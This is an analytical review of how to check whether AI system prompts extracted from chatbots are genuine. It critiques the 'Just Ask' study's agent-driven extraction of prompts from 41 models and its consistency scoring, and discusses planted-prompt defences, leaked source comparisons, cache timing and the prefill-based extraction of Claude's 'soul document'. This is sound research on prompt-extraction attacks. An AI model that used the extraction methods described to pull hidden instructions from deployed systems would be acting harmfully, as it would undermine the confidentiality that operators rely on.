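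Apparently no one has published a test of a model judge that decides, without the true prompt, whether a candidate is genuine. Such a judge could detect contradictions or a product name that doesn't belong. Otherwise it would have to rely on plausibility, and models can invent plausible prompts. A fair test would mix copies of known prompts with texts that many different models produced when asked for a system prompt they didn't have, and would count both the copies the judge rejected and the inventions it accepted.

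## A study of 41 models that relied on consistency

*Just Ask*, published in January 2026 and revised in June, reports extracting the system prompts of all 41 models tested. Zheng and colleagues based this claim on agreement among the replies. They used no trained classifier and, for most of the models, had no known prompt to compare with. The claim is well supported for a few products whose prompts are known from other sources. For many of the other models, it is unclear whether there was a prompt to extract.

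### How the score works

A coding agent questioned each model through OpenRouter, with a budget of 20 attempts per model. It could choose from 28 kinds of request, half of them single messages and half spread over several turns. To pick the next kind of request $s$, it calculated

$$\text{UCB}(s)=\bar r_s+\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_s}}$$

Here $n_s$ is the number of attempts with that kind of request, $\bar r_s$ is the share of them that succeeded, and $N$ is the number of attempts of all kinds. The second term favours kinds of request the agent has rarely tried.

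To decide what counted as a success, the researchers compared embeddings of the extracted texts. If $a$ and $a'$ are two texts obtained with the same kind of request, and $b$ is a text obtained with a different kind, the consistency score is

$$C=\frac{\cos(a,a')+\cos(a,b)}{2}$$

The first cosine measures self-consistency and the second measures cross-query consistency. A score of at least 0.7 counted as a successful extraction. The success rate depends heavily on that choice:

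| Threshold | Models that pass | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 41 | 100% |
| 0.75 | 37 | 90.2% |
| 0.80 | 30 | 73.2% |
| 0.85 | 19 | 46.3% |

The lowest score was 0.715, so the threshold of 0.7 rejected no model. The researchers say they chose that value by looking at similarity scores from successful and failed attempts. Without ground truth, they would have needed another way to tell which attempts had succeeded, and *Just Ask* does not describe one.

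Averaging also lets a high score on one measure make up for a low score on the other. GLM-4.7, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 0.931 for self-consistency but only 0.650 for cross-query consistency, and passed with an average of 0.791. Six of the 41 models fell below 0.7 on one of the two measures. Requiring at least 0.7 on both would have made the success rate 85 per cent.

The score was also the agent's reward, so it may have influenced which texts the agent found. The agent learned to favor requests that produced consistent answers, and a model's default self-description may be the most consistent answer it can give. This is an inference from the study's design, and the researchers did not test it.

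The source of some scores is also unclear. According to a caption, the researchers recorded self-consistency for only two models, but the table below it gives a value for all 41. In the January version, a log for MiniMax M2.1 records a single extraction with "no additional validation needed". The table still gives that model a self-consistency of 0.747 and a cross-query consistency of 0.827, both of which require at least two texts. The researchers may have run more queries later, but they don't say so.

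### Comparisons with known prompts

The best evidence for the method comes from products whose prompts the researchers could check. The text they extracted from Grok 4.1 Fast had a similarity of 0.89 to the prompt that xAI published on GitHub. It included the policy section with its tags, the principle of "maximal truthfulness" and details of the SuperGrok subscription. The text they extracted for Explore, a specialised agent inside Claude Code, had a similarity of 0.94 to a prompt that others had recovered by decompiling the software. Both versions forbid the agent to create, modify or delete files. The June revision adds a comparison with the source of Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant, which gave a similarity of 0.872.

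A model would be unlikely to invent so many correct details, so these are convincing extractions of the prompts' content. Versions of all three prompts were publicly available, so the models could have learned some of the text in training, but copying from the prompt is still the more likely explanation for such close matches.

The researchers also compared consistency with similarity to known prompts in four models and report a correlation of 0.94. They measured each model at three points as the conversation went on. The later two points were:

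| Model | Consistency, midway | True similarity, midway | Consistency, at the end | True similarity, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 3 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

Consistency was higher than true similarity at all 12 points. The gap was largest close to the threshold, at 0.10 to 0.12 for the three texts that scored between 0.70 and 0.75.

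The 12 published pairs of figures give a correlation of about 0.99, so the reported 0.94 must come from other data or another calculation. Both quantities rise as a conversation gets longer, which would by itself produce a strong correlation. More importantly, all four models had a prompt to reveal, so the correlation shows that agreement increases as the model reveals more of a real prompt, but not how high an invented prompt would score.

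As a third check, the researchers compared the structure of their texts with published work on how models rank instructions from different sources. They say that 91 per cent of the 46 texts (one for each of the 41 models and five for the agents in Claude Code) contain an explicit order of priority, as that work would predict. But a model that has learned what system prompts look like could also include such an order in a prompt it made up.

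The paper's tables also contradict the 91 per cent figure. In the January version, the table of all 41 models marks a priority order for only 12. Even if all five Claude Code texts had one, the total would be 17 of 46, or 37 per cent. The marks in that table differ only by whether a model is closed. All 12 closed models are marked as having all five components that the researchers looked for, and the other 29 are marked as having the same three. A shorter table in the same version marks four of its ten models differently. The marks are therefore poor evidence of what any particular text contained.

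### Whether the targets had a system prompt

The three products used as checks certainly have system prompts. However, *Just Ask* classes 23 of the 41 targets as open-weight models and another six as community fine-tunes, which are versions that other people have trained further. Such models may receive no system prompt when the user supplies none. The researchers do not say whether their OpenRouter targets had system prompts, and they ran no empty-prompt control.

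One of the targets, Qwen3-235B, probably had no system prompt, because Qwen3 models have no default system message. Unless a hosting company added one, the study recorded a successful extraction, with a score of 0.86, from a model with no system prompt. This is an inference, because nobody has published the full input.

The wording of the requests adds to the doubt. The most common kind of request, which contributed to successful extractions 67 times, invited the model to reflect on its values and the guidelines that shape its behaviour. A model with no system prompt can answer that truthfully from its training, and the study would count the answer as an extracted prompt.

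The researchers' grading fits this explanation. They rated 2 per cent of the extractions as verbatim, 29 per cent as detailed in meaning, and 68 per cent as basic identity and generic guidelines, which for 41 models means 1, 12 and 28. The only verbatim text came from Grok. The 28 generic texts could be default self-descriptions from models with no system prompt, so the grading is hard to reconcile with the abstract's claim of "full or near-complete system prompt recovery". Counting only the two better grades as successes gives 13 of 41, or about 32 per cent, and some of those 13 could also be mistaken.

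The number of turns needed is also ambiguous. Closed models took 4.8 turns on average, open-weight models 2.4 and fine-tunes 1.3. The researchers attribute the difference to commercial investment in safety. That may be right, but a fine-tune with no system prompt may also answer immediately because it has nothing to protect.

The researchers found that 96 per cent of the 46 texts mention avoiding harm, 83 per cent rule out help with illegal activity, and 46 per cent rule out malware or cyberattacks. They infer that many providers lack comprehensive safety policies. If many of the texts are default self-descriptions, the percentages instead show which subjects models mention when asked about their values. A provider could train a model to refuse requests for malware without mentioning malware in the system prompt.

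### High scores for generic or contradictory texts

*Just Ask* illustrates the score with two texts from an unnamed model. In one, the model says it is a helpful, harmless and honest AI assistant from "Company Y" that declines harmful requests. In the other, it emphasises helpfulness, safety and truthfulness, and refuses to help with illegal activities. Their similarity is 0.891, which the researchers describe as a successful extraction "with high confidence". But nearly any commercial chatbot could produce either text without a system prompt.

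Grok's text scored almost the same, 0.89, against xAI's published prompt. An embedding score that high can therefore mean either that a model revealed many specific details or that the two texts contain the same generic principles. The study doesn't report the similarity floor, so readers have no baseline for either result. The worked example in the January version also applies a threshold of 0.6 instead of 0.7.

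Texts that contradict each other about basic facts can also pass. Step3's texts listed three different developers, depending on the request, and passed with a score of 0.770. Those from Trinity Mini, an Arcee AI model, listed both OpenAI and DeepSeek as its developer and scored 0.876, slightly above Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.874.

The score partly reflects this confusion. Nine of the models that named a wrong developer can be matched to the table of results. Their average score is 0.79, compared with 0.85 for the other 32, but all nine passed. An embedding summarises a whole text, so a wrong company name changes it only slightly if the surrounding paragraphs about honesty and safety stay the same.

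### The test with planted prompts

The researchers also planted known prompts in four models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast) to test whether protective instructions prevent extraction. They measured how similar the extracted text was to the planted prompt under three conditions: no protection, a one-sentence request not to share the details, and a long passage listing extraction techniques and a reply to use against them.

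| Model | No protection | One sentence | Long passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.600 | 0.616 | 0.507 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.783 | 0.754 | 0.612 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.702 | 0.652 | 0.578 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.790 | 0.682 | 0.651 |
| Average | 0.719 | 0.676 | 0.587 |

This could have been the study's most rigorous test of extraction because the prompts were known, but the researchers built the planted prompts from texts they had already extracted from the same models. The template includes the names of the model and its developer, instructions to be helpful, safe and honest, and a list of common refusals. If the earlier texts were default self-descriptions, each planted prompt resembled what the model would have said anyway. A model that ignored the planted prompt and described itself from training could then still get a high similarity score.

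To tell the two apart, the researchers could have asked the same questions without the planted prompt and compared those replies with the prompt too. Only the additional similarity found when the prompt was present would be evidence of copying.

Without that comparison, the defences are also hard to judge. The long passage reduced the average score by 18.4 per cent, but every model stayed above 0.5, so the researchers conclude that substantial information still leaked. Suppose a default self-description would score 0.5 against these prompts. The part of the average score above that level would then fall from 0.219 to 0.087, or by 60 per cent. The defence would be much better than it looks, and Claude's 0.507 would indicate almost no leak.

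Earlier designs included secrets such as keys in the prompts. Random secrets would have made the test more decisive by showing whether the extracted text came from the context, but the researchers dropped them because they "proved impractical to extract" and rarely appear in real prompts. The difficulty may mean that models withhold keys more often than ordinary instructions. It may also mean that the method mostly collected descriptions of the prompts rather than copies. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues obtained random strings from most of the models they tested, so such a test is feasible, though a researcher steered their agent.

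### A later check against leaked source code

In March 2026, the source code of Claude Code became public through a file in a software package. The researchers compared it with their January extractions and reported an accuracy of 85 to 95 per cent in their online gallery of extracted prompts, *System Prompt Open* (2026). They don't explain there how they calculated this figure.

This is strong evidence that the Claude Code texts were largely genuine, but it also shows errors that the consistency scores did not reveal. One text omitted two entire sections and about 40 per cent of the detailed rules on code style. Another added short reasons that do not appear in the source. In January, the five texts had scored between 0.90 and 0.95 for consistency, among the highest in the study.

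The June revision also contains less favourable comparisons. The researchers compared the text extracted from five production systems with reference texts, and four of the five scored below 0.7. They don't identify the reference texts for three closed products, Cursor, Perplexity and Copilot, so a low score could mean the extraction was poor or the reference was wrong or out of date.

*System Prompt Open* also describes fine-tuned models that returned fragments of the base model's system prompt, and reports that Qwen-2.5 sometimes began its replies with a known GPT-4 preamble. Fine-tuning does not put the base model's prompt into the new model's context, so such fragments could come from a prompt the model learned in training. The gallery presents them as revealed system prompt material but gives no transcripts or counts. Qwen-2.5 is not one of the study's 41 models.

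### Reception and revision

The January version claimed that high consistency scores "reliably indicate accurate extraction", and its list of limitations did not mention that models can agree on an invented text. The June revision acknowledges that consistency measures agreement and not accuracy. This matters for every target without a known prompt.

The machine learning conference ICML lists *Just Ask* on its website, so the paper has probably passed peer review. The lay summary there still says that the method recovered the hidden instructions "nearly every time". Promptfoo, a company that makes security tests for language models, includes the result in its catalogue of vulnerabilities, but attributes it to the paper and documents no independent reproduction.

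Anyone with enough computing power could begin a reproduction with the open-weight models by running them with an empty context, sending the same requests and calculating the same score. If these models also scored above 0.7, passing that threshold would be no evidence that a prompt existed. *System Prompt Open* invites people to submit new prompts and tells them to verify each one by repeating the extraction and calculating its self-consistency.

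## Evidence that does not depend on the model's own account

Repeating an extraction, as *System Prompt Open* advises, only adds more output from the same model, which can be wrong about its own prompt. In July 2025 a user asked Grok 4 Heavy whether it was refusing to show its system prompt because the prompt told it to, and it said yes. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison at first thought the refusal was deliberate, then added that it might be a display fault, because the prompt apparently contains tags that the web page failed to show. The model's answer didn't help decide between these explanations. Better evidence comes from the developer, the software around the model, or measurements.

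### Prompts that developers publish

The simplest check is to compare the candidate prompt with one the developer has published. A close match is evidence that both the content and the wording are genuine, provided the model could not have reproduced the published text from its training data or a web search. A mismatch is harder to interpret, because the developer may have published only part of the prompt or a different version.

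Few companies make this comparison possible. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), which covers eight AI companies, only Anthropic and xAI published the system prompts of their leading products.

Anthropic has published its system prompts for Claude's website and mobile apps since August 2024, and it keeps older versions online. Willison (2026) points out in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* that Anthropic does not publish the prompts for Claude Code or Claude Cowork, its assistant for office work.

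Even for the apps, the published text leaves out the descriptions of the model's tools. *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (Willison, 2026) reports that Claude, when asked for them, listed 23 tools, including some for recipes, weather and sports results. The published prompt confirms at least one of the names, tool_search, because it instructs Claude to use that tool. A user could confirm other tools by watching the product use them, but the exact descriptions would come only from the model.

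The unpublished part of a system prompt can be long. Willison (2025), in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, counted 6,471 tokens of instructions for web search alone in a leaked copy of the Claude 4 prompt. Thousands of tokens in that copy have no counterpart in the published prompt, so comparing the two can neither confirm nor refute them.

It can also be hard to find out what is missing without asking the model. The prompt for Claude Fable 5 mentioned a tool for ending abusive conversations, but the one for Fable 5.1 did not. When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about the tool, it described detailed rules for using it, which it attributed to blocks of text that follow the core prompt and depend on which features are switched on. Willison concluded that crucial portions of the prompt remain unpublished. He is probably right, since Anthropic acknowledges that it uses unpublished versions,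 but the evidence for the rules is still the model's own account.

Publication sometimes supports a claim that looked doubtful. Claude told usize about a hidden "ethics reminder", and the prompt published in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) lists one called ethics_reminder among six reminders and warnings that Anthropic may send to Claude. This makes it more likely that usize's reminder was real. The list doesn't include the reminder's wording, so we can't tell from it whether Claude described the reminder accurately.

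A candidate also has to be compared with the version that was current when it was obtained. The Opus 5 page has versions dated 30 October and 9 November 2026. The later one replaces Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2 and omits the earlier mention of safety measures for research on language models. Someone who extracted the prompt perfectly on 5 November and compared it with the later version would find several apparent errors.

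A single line is a poor way to date a candidate prompt, because Anthropic sometimes restores lines it has removed. An instruction to avoid words such as "genuinely" and "honestly" was in the Opus 4.6 prompt, disappeared from the Opus 4.7 prompt and returned in the Fable 5.1 prompt. Willison's dated record of the published versions makes it easier to find the one that best matches the whole candidate.

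The published prompts have a placeholder where the prompt in use presumably has the current date. If a candidate contains the placeholder instead of a date, it probably came from the published page, through training or a web search. Alternatively, the operator's software may have failed to fill in the date.

xAI began to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub after two incidents in which someone had changed them without authorisation. By late 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute, the collection covered Grok 3, Grok 4 and two features on the social network X. It also included text that xAI inserts before requests from developers who use its programming interface. That last item is especially useful, because hidden text of this kind can spoil an empty-prompt control.

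The collection has not always been complete. In July 2025, after Grok had posted antisemitic messages, xAI partly blamed an instruction telling the model it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison found that this line never appeared in the history of the published prompts, which xAI updated by hand. Someone who extracted the line that week and couldn't find it on GitHub might have wrongly concluded that Grok had made it up.

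A collection can also become outdated. In May 2026, SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a summary page on a site that tracks software projects, listed xAI's collection as last changed six months earlier. The page itself may have been out of date, but if it was right, the collection was of little use for checking newer Grok models.

### The Claude 3 comparison

Zhang and colleagues compared the prompt they extracted from Claude 3 Sonnet with an official version of Claude 3's prompt that Amanda Askell, a researcher at Anthropic, had posted. The official version was dated 4 March 2024, and they extracted theirs on 13 March in Spanish, French and Portuguese.

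Both the posted and the extracted text put the end of Claude's knowledge at August 2023, so the model is unlikely to have learned Askell's post in training. The passages that agree are therefore good evidence that the extraction worked. The main differences were:

| Subject | Posted text | All three extractions |
|---|---|---|
| Contested views, stereotyping and controversial topics | Three sentences | Missing |
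| Links and videos | Not mentioned | One sentence saying that Claude can't open them |
| Telling the user about the limits of its knowledge | Allowed when relevant | Missing |
| Current date | Given once, then called "the above date" | Given in full twice |

Zhang and colleagues discuss only the first two differences. The three missing sentences make up about 41 per cent of the posted text's words, so text recall could be at most about 0.59. This extraction would therefore fail the researchers' own threshold of 90 per cent. Either the model copied its prompt badly, or the posted text was the wrong standard to judge the extraction by.

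The position of the changes supports the researchers' suggestion that Anthropic had updated the prompt. The three missing sentences are consecutive in the posted text, and the extra sentence appears exactly where they would have been, as if someone had replaced one passage with another. Nine days is also long enough for an update, since the two published versions for Opus 5 are ten days apart.

The repeated date is further evidence that the extracted wording is Anthropic's. Anthropic's published prompt for Claude 4 also repeats the date at this point instead of referring back to it. However, a model translating its prompt could have replaced "the above date" with the date itself.

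Alternatively, Anthropic may have used two versions at the same time, and Askell may have posted the one for a different Claude 3 model or a different kind of chat. This would explain the first two differences just as well as an update would. Anthropic does use several versions now, but according to Willison, the published prompts for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 in 2025 differed only in the description of the model and one full stop.

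The model could also have made mistakes. The three extractions are less independent than they look, because the researchers sent essentially the same request on the same day and changed only the target language. A model might tend to skip instructions about controversial topics, and many chatbots say they can't open links, so the extra sentence could have come from a default self-description. But all three replies omitted the same sentences and added the same long sentence in the same place. In each, the added sentence includes an instruction for Claude to ask the user to paste "text or image content" into the conversation. Such consistent errors are possible, but less likely than a difference between versions.

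The missing clause permitting Claude to tell users about the limits of its knowledge is harder to explain. A similar clause appears in the Claude 4 prompt, so Anthropic may have removed it and later restored it. Alternatively, Sonnet's version may never have had it, or the model may have dropped it while copying the rest correctly.

Anthropic's archive does not go back far enough to settle the matter. Willison (2024) recorded in *Anthropic Release Notes* that it began with prompts for Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all dated 12 July 2024, and had none for Claude 3 Sonnet. These later prompts could still provide indirect evidence. If one of them contains the sentence about links, the model can hardly have invented that sentence in March. Distinguishing an update from a second version would require a dated record from Anthropic.

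### Reading the prompt in a program's source code

Some AI products, such as command-line coding assistants, run partly on the user's computer and assemble their instructions there before sending them to the model, so the text is often in the program's files. Anyone can read it there if the source code is public. Otherwise, it may be possible to decompile the program, that is, turn it back into something like source code. Either method can reveal the exact wording without asking the model.

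xAI published the code of Grok Build, its command-line coding assistant, in July 2026. Willison found the main system prompt in one file and the prompt for subagents, the helpers that the main agent can start, in another. Only the subagent prompt forbids the model to reveal its contents. A candidate with such a rule would therefore be at least partly wrong if it came from the main agent, but the rule would be genuine if it came from a subagent.

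The extracted prompt and the published code must also come from the same version of the program. xAI released the code as a single commit, or recorded change, so there is no history of earlier prompts. If a candidate extracted in June contained a sentence that is missing from the July code, the model might have invented the sentence or xAI might have deleted it. The program was changing at the time, as xAI had switched off a feature that uploaded users' files to its servers just days before the release.

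The comparison between extracted Claude Code prompts and that program's leaked source has the same weakness, because the source became public about two months after the extractions. Some of the omissions and additions may reflect changes to the software rather than errors by the model. A safer method is to record the program's version number at the time of extraction and compare the candidate with that version's code.

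Source code may also contain only a template that the program fills in each time it runs. Grok Build includes tools modelled on those of other coding assistants, and Willison thinks it may switch between them depending on the user's existing settings, though he is not sure. If so, two people running the same version could have different tool instructions in their prompts.

Reading the request that the program sends would remove this uncertainty, but the provider can still add text after the request arrives, as xAI has done for developers. A sentence missing from the program might therefore still be in the model's context.

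### Comparing behaviour

A researcher can also test a candidate prompt by giving it to the same model as a system prompt, sending the same ordinary questions to this copy and to the real service, and comparing the answers. *Has My System Prompt Been Used?* (2025) addresses prompt membership inference, the task of deciding in this way whether a particular prompt was in use.

Zhang and colleagues used a related method to identify the model behind a service. They gave their extracted prompt $g$ to each model $m$ in a set of candidates $\mathcal{M}$, and chose the model whose replies $s'$ were most similar to a set of replies $\mathbf{s}$ from the service:

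$$m^*=\arg\max_{m\in\mathcal{M}}\ \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim m(g)}\big[\text{Rouge-L}(\mathbf{s},s')\big]$$

Rouge-L here means the F1 version of the score. The researchers built 60 services from six models, with ten prompts each, and collected 20 replies from each at a temperature of 1. They identified the right model for 43 of the 60 services (71.7 per cent), compared with about 17 per cent expected from random guessing.

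This result shows that models behave differently even with the same prompt, so a researcher testing a prompt has to know which model the service uses. That can be uncertain even when the product displays the model's name. According to the published prompt for Opus 5, safeguards redirect some queries from Fable 5 and its successors to Opus 5. Anthropic says the safeguards trigger in less than 5 per cent of sessions on average. Including redirected queries in a comparison could produce a difference unrelated to the candidate prompt.

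If the model is known, an ordinary statistical test can compare the two sets of answers. Let $\bar S_{\text{same}}$ be the average similarity between two answers from the same source, and $\bar S_{\text{different}}$ the average similarity between one answer from the service and one from the copy, always for the same question. The test uses the difference:

$$T=\bar S_{\text{same}}-\bar S_{\text{different}}$$

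If the candidate is correct, it should make no difference which answers came from the service. The researcher can therefore swap the labels at random many times, separately for each question, and recalculate $T$ each time. If the original $T$ is larger than 95 per cent of the shuffled values, the two sources probably differ.

With this threshold, the test wrongly rejects about one correct candidate in 20, if the two set-ups are otherwise the same. How often it accepts a false candidate depends on what is wrong with the candidate and which questions the researcher asks. If the library's candidate lacked the 80-word limit, long answers would soon reveal the omission. A wrong closing time would show up only when someone asked about Friday evenings.

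Suppose that a false rule affects a share $a$ of possible questions, and the researcher picks $k$ questions at random. The chance that none of them involves the rule is

$$(1-a)^k$$

If a rule affects 2 per cent of questions, a random set of 50 has a 36 per cent chance of missing it, and a set of 150 has a 5 per cent chance. It is better to write questions for each sentence in the candidate prompt, but these may still miss real rules that the candidate left out.

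Some sentences in a system prompt don't visibly change the model's answer to any question. If training already makes a model polite and careful with personal data, it will behave the same with or without a line telling it to be. Models also tend to invent rules of this kind, so the test is weakest for the sentences that most need checking.

Informal trials by Willison show how little an instruction may affect a model's answers. The prompt for Claude 3.7 told the model to number the letters in a word before counting them, and Anthropic dropped this instruction for Claude 4. Sonnet 4 still counted the letters in "strawberry" correctly, both in the app and through the API. It gave the same wrong answer to a modified riddle in both places, and adding an old instruction for puzzles to its system prompt did not fix this. These were a few trials with one model, but none of the answers would have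 revealed whether the instruction was there.

A very specific instruction can be recognizable in the model's replies. The published prompt for Fable 5.1 includes an example in which a parent asks for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog, and Claude offers a skateboarding axolotl instead. Willison sent the same request, and the reply offered the axolotl in nearly the same words. Few models would produce that reply by chance, so it is good evidence that the example was in the prompt. Sending the request to the same model without a system prompt would show whether it had learned the example in training.

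Even a perfect match in behaviour does not establish the wording. "Keep every answer under 80 words" and "Never write 80 words or more" should produce much the same answers. If each possible answer has the same probability under both prompts, no number of questions can distinguish them. The test can therefore support a candidate's content, but quoting the text requires other evidence.

### Token counts and cache timing

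Many APIs report how many tokens the model received, usually because developers pay by the token. If that count includes hidden text, it limits how long a genuine candidate can be. For example, if a developer sends 20 tokens and the API reports 620, the hidden text and formatting total about 600 tokens. A 3,000-token candidate must then contain a lot of text that is not in the prompt. A 590-token candidate is consistent with the count, but so is any other text of that length.

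The candidate prompt has to be counted with the same model's tokeniser, because models divide text into tokens differently. Extra tokens might come from tool definitions instead of the system prompt. A service might also leave its own text out of the reported count, so the absence of extra tokens does not prove there is no hidden prompt. Most consumer apps don't show a token count.

Length would still be a useful check when copies differ as much as the two copies of the Opus 4.6 prompt that *AISPA* compared. A reliable figure for the prompt's total length, from a chat with the same settings, would show which copy was closer to complete.

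Cache timing could in principle give information about a prompt's opening words. When requests begin with the same text, a service can save time and money by storing and reusing its calculations for that text, but only up to the first token that differs. A faster reply or a lower charge may therefore indicate that two requests have the same opening.

How much this could reveal depends on where changing text, such as the date, appears in the prompt. In the Claude 4 prompt, the current date came in the second sentence, so only the short passage before it could be reused from one day to the next. In the Fable 5.1 prompt, the date comes a few lines from the end, which Willison says makes sense for caching. Nearly the whole text can then be reused.

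Response time can support a guess about how a system prompt begins, but it can't reveal the wording. Response time also varies for unrelated reasons, such as a busy server, and an operator can keep separate caches for different customers. A fast reply alone is therefore weak evidence that a candidate prompt is genuine.

### Details newer than the training data

A system prompt often contains information that the model could not have learned in training. The published prompt for Opus 5, for example, gives the model's reliable knowledge cutoff as the end of May 2026. It also includes a notice that Anthropic suspended access to two other models on 12 June and restored it on 1 July. According to the prompt, Claude knows about these events "only from this notice". If Opus 5 gave both dates when web search was off and the user had not mentioned them, the dates almost certainly came from text in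 its context.

A model's training data can extend past the date its reliable knowledge ends. Willison noticed that Claude 4's system prompt gave January 2025 as the end of its reliable knowledge, while Anthropic's table of models gave March 2025 for the training data. A candidate prompt that mentioned an event from February 2025 could therefore have drawn on training. Details several months newer than both dates are safer evidence.

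A tool named in a prompt may be older than it seems. The prompt for Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, refers to a tool search feature that Anthropic had described in November 2025. The model's reliable knowledge ran to January 2026, so it could have learned about the feature in training. The name would be much better evidence that the prompt is genuine if Anthropic had first announced the tool in March 2026.

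The current date, which revealed GPT-5's hidden text, is also easy to check. Zhang and colleagues extracted a text from ChatGPT in German, Korean, Portuguese and Chinese, and every version gave 1 November 2023 as the current date and January 2022 as the knowledge cutoff. The current date must have come from the context. The rest of the text covers only which model ChatGPT is, who trained it and its knowledge cutoff, all of which it might have learned in training.

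Zhang and colleagues call their extractions from Google's Bard consistent. The German, Spanish, French and Dutch versions all describe Bard as a language model from Google that can write, translate and answer questions. Only the German one also asks the user for feedback. A default self-description could account for nearly everything in these versions.

A recent detail is evidence only for the line that contains it. Suppose a library announced a book sale last week, and its chatbot returns a prompt with the correct date of the sale, followed by a rule against discussing politics. The date must have come from the chatbot's context, but the model may have made up the rule. The date doesn't prove the wording of its own line either, because a model can write a new sentence around a genuine detail.

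The detail shows that there is hidden text, even if most of the candidate is invented. That text may not be a system prompt, because an application can also supply the date through a tool or in a note attached to the user's message.

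## A genuine text that was not a system prompt

A candidate can also reproduce a real document that isn't in the model's context. In November 2025, on the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, Richard Weiss tried to extract its system prompt. Several replies included a section labelled "soul_overview". According to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Accidentally Gives the World a Peek Into Its Model’s ‘Soul’*, Weiss then asked for that section, and Claude returned a long document about how it should behave. The text he published has about 14,000 tokens and became known as the soul document. It was based on a real document that Anthropic had used to train the model.

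### The evidence before confirmation

Weiss had seen earlier Claude models invent opening sections, so he first considered whether this was another invention. He regenerated the reply ten times and says in his post, which Willison quotes, that the only deviation was a dropped parenthetical. But all ten replies followed the same earlier conversation, so something in it could have steered them towards the same text.

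Weiss then compared his text with one that another user, janbamjan, had obtained from a different starting context. He reported in a comment on LessWrong, the forum where he had published the document, that some sections matched word for word. This makes it unlikely that his own conversation had produced those sections. The comparison is weaker evidence for the sections that did not match exactly.

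Replies in the consumer app varied too much for Weiss to assemble the whole document, so he used Anthropic's API with prefilling, a technique in which the user writes the beginning of the model's reply and the model continues it. He ran several continuations in parallel and looked for a consensus. When he continued past the apparent end of the document, 20 completions of five tokens each showed no consensus.

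The hypothetical rates from the earlier discussion of temperature illustrate this. If a model gives the right token a probability of 0.999 at each step, it will produce the same five tokens in 99.5 per cent of completions, or nearly all of the 20. If it is composing and gives its most likely token a probability of 0.7 at each step, it will pick that token all five times in only about 17 per cent of completions, or three or four of the 20.

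Weiss's best evidence against free invention is probably that the model's outputs stopped matching after the end of the document. If they had matched only because of a low temperature, they should have kept matching past that point, assuming he used the same settings throughout.

The test finds the end of what the model can recite, which may not be the end of the document. When someone suggested that sections were missing, Weiss replied that he would need to see more evidence. His test is evidence against another section directly after the last one, provided that the model had learned it equally well. It can't rule out a section that the model had learned badly, or a separate document. Weiss noted that anyone looking for other internal documents would first have to find how they begin.

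He also found that the words after "develop" in the first sentence varied a great deal between attempts, usually without affecting the rest of the paragraph. In the version Willison quotes, that sentence describes Anthropic's mission as developing AI "that is safe, beneficial, and understandable". A journalist might well quote this opening sentence, although its wording is less certain than most of the document's.

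### Doubts about the document

Weiss conceded that he could not "rule out 'consistent hallucination' mechanically", though he did not think it was the most likely explanation. He also found that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, could not reproduce the document, but this did not rule out that Opus 4.5 had made it up and was repeating the same invention each time.

Another doubt concerned authorship. In reply to a commenter, Weiss argued that the text's style revealed more about who wrote it than about where the model had got it, since Anthropic's staff might have had an AI assistant draft some sections. The company's later practice supports him. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which succeeded this document, lists "several Claude models" among its authors. A passage that sounds like Claude may therefore be Claude's invention or a faithful copy of something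 Claude helped to write.

A separate post claimed that Anthropic had not trained the base model of Opus 4.5 on the document. A base model comes from the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a huge collection. Weiss could not test the claim because the public API gives access only to the finished model, but he agreed that the document was probably not in that collection. Even if the claim is correct, Anthropic could have used the document in a later stage.

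### The confirmation and its limits

By 2 December 2025, Amanda Askell of Anthropic had confirmed, in posts that Willison quotes, that the text "is based on a real document" and that Anthropic had trained Claude on it, "including in SL". SL stands for supervised learning, in which developers train a model on examples of the output they want. She wrote "including", so Anthropic may also have used it in other stages of training.

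Askell had been working on the document, so her statement is strong evidence that it existed and that Anthropic trained Claude on it. She was more careful about the wording of the extractions, writing that they "aren't always completely accurate" but that most are "pretty faithful to the underlying document". She was describing extractions as a group, and in the quoted posts she does not endorse any particular version or identify any errors.

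Some reports lost that distinction. The Decoder's *Leaked "soul doc" reveals how Anthropic programs Claude's character* says she called the version Weiss published pretty faithful. Gizmodo reports that all ten of his regenerated replies had exactly the same text, without mentioning the dropped parenthetical. Both changes are small, but they make the wording seem better established than it was. In *Personal thoughts on Opus 4.5's soul document*, Weiss (2026) himself warns that he can't be sure some of the phrases he discusses are in the official document.

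Askell explained that people inside Anthropic had come to call the text the "soul doc", and that Claude had evidently picked this up. The title in the extracted text may therefore be a nickname the model learned in training rather than a heading from the document.

### Comparing it with the published constitution

In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, a description of the values and behaviour it wants the model to have. In *Claude's new constitution*, Willison (2026) gives the document's length as over 35,000 tokens. In its announcement, also titled *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic explains that it uses the document at several stages of training. Claude also uses it to generate training data, some of which helps later models learn the constitution.

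Two Anthropic employees who shared the announcement on LessWrong wrote that the constitution contains almost all of the soul document's content but is more than twice as long. A commenter in the same discussion described the changes to the older material as light copyediting and linked to a summary of the differences, which was written mostly by Claude and only briefly reviewed by a human.

These statements support the extraction less directly than they seem to, because "soul document" can mean either Anthropic's internal original or the copy that Weiss obtained. If the employees meant the original, they were comparing two company documents, and their remark doesn't show whether Weiss's copy is accurate.

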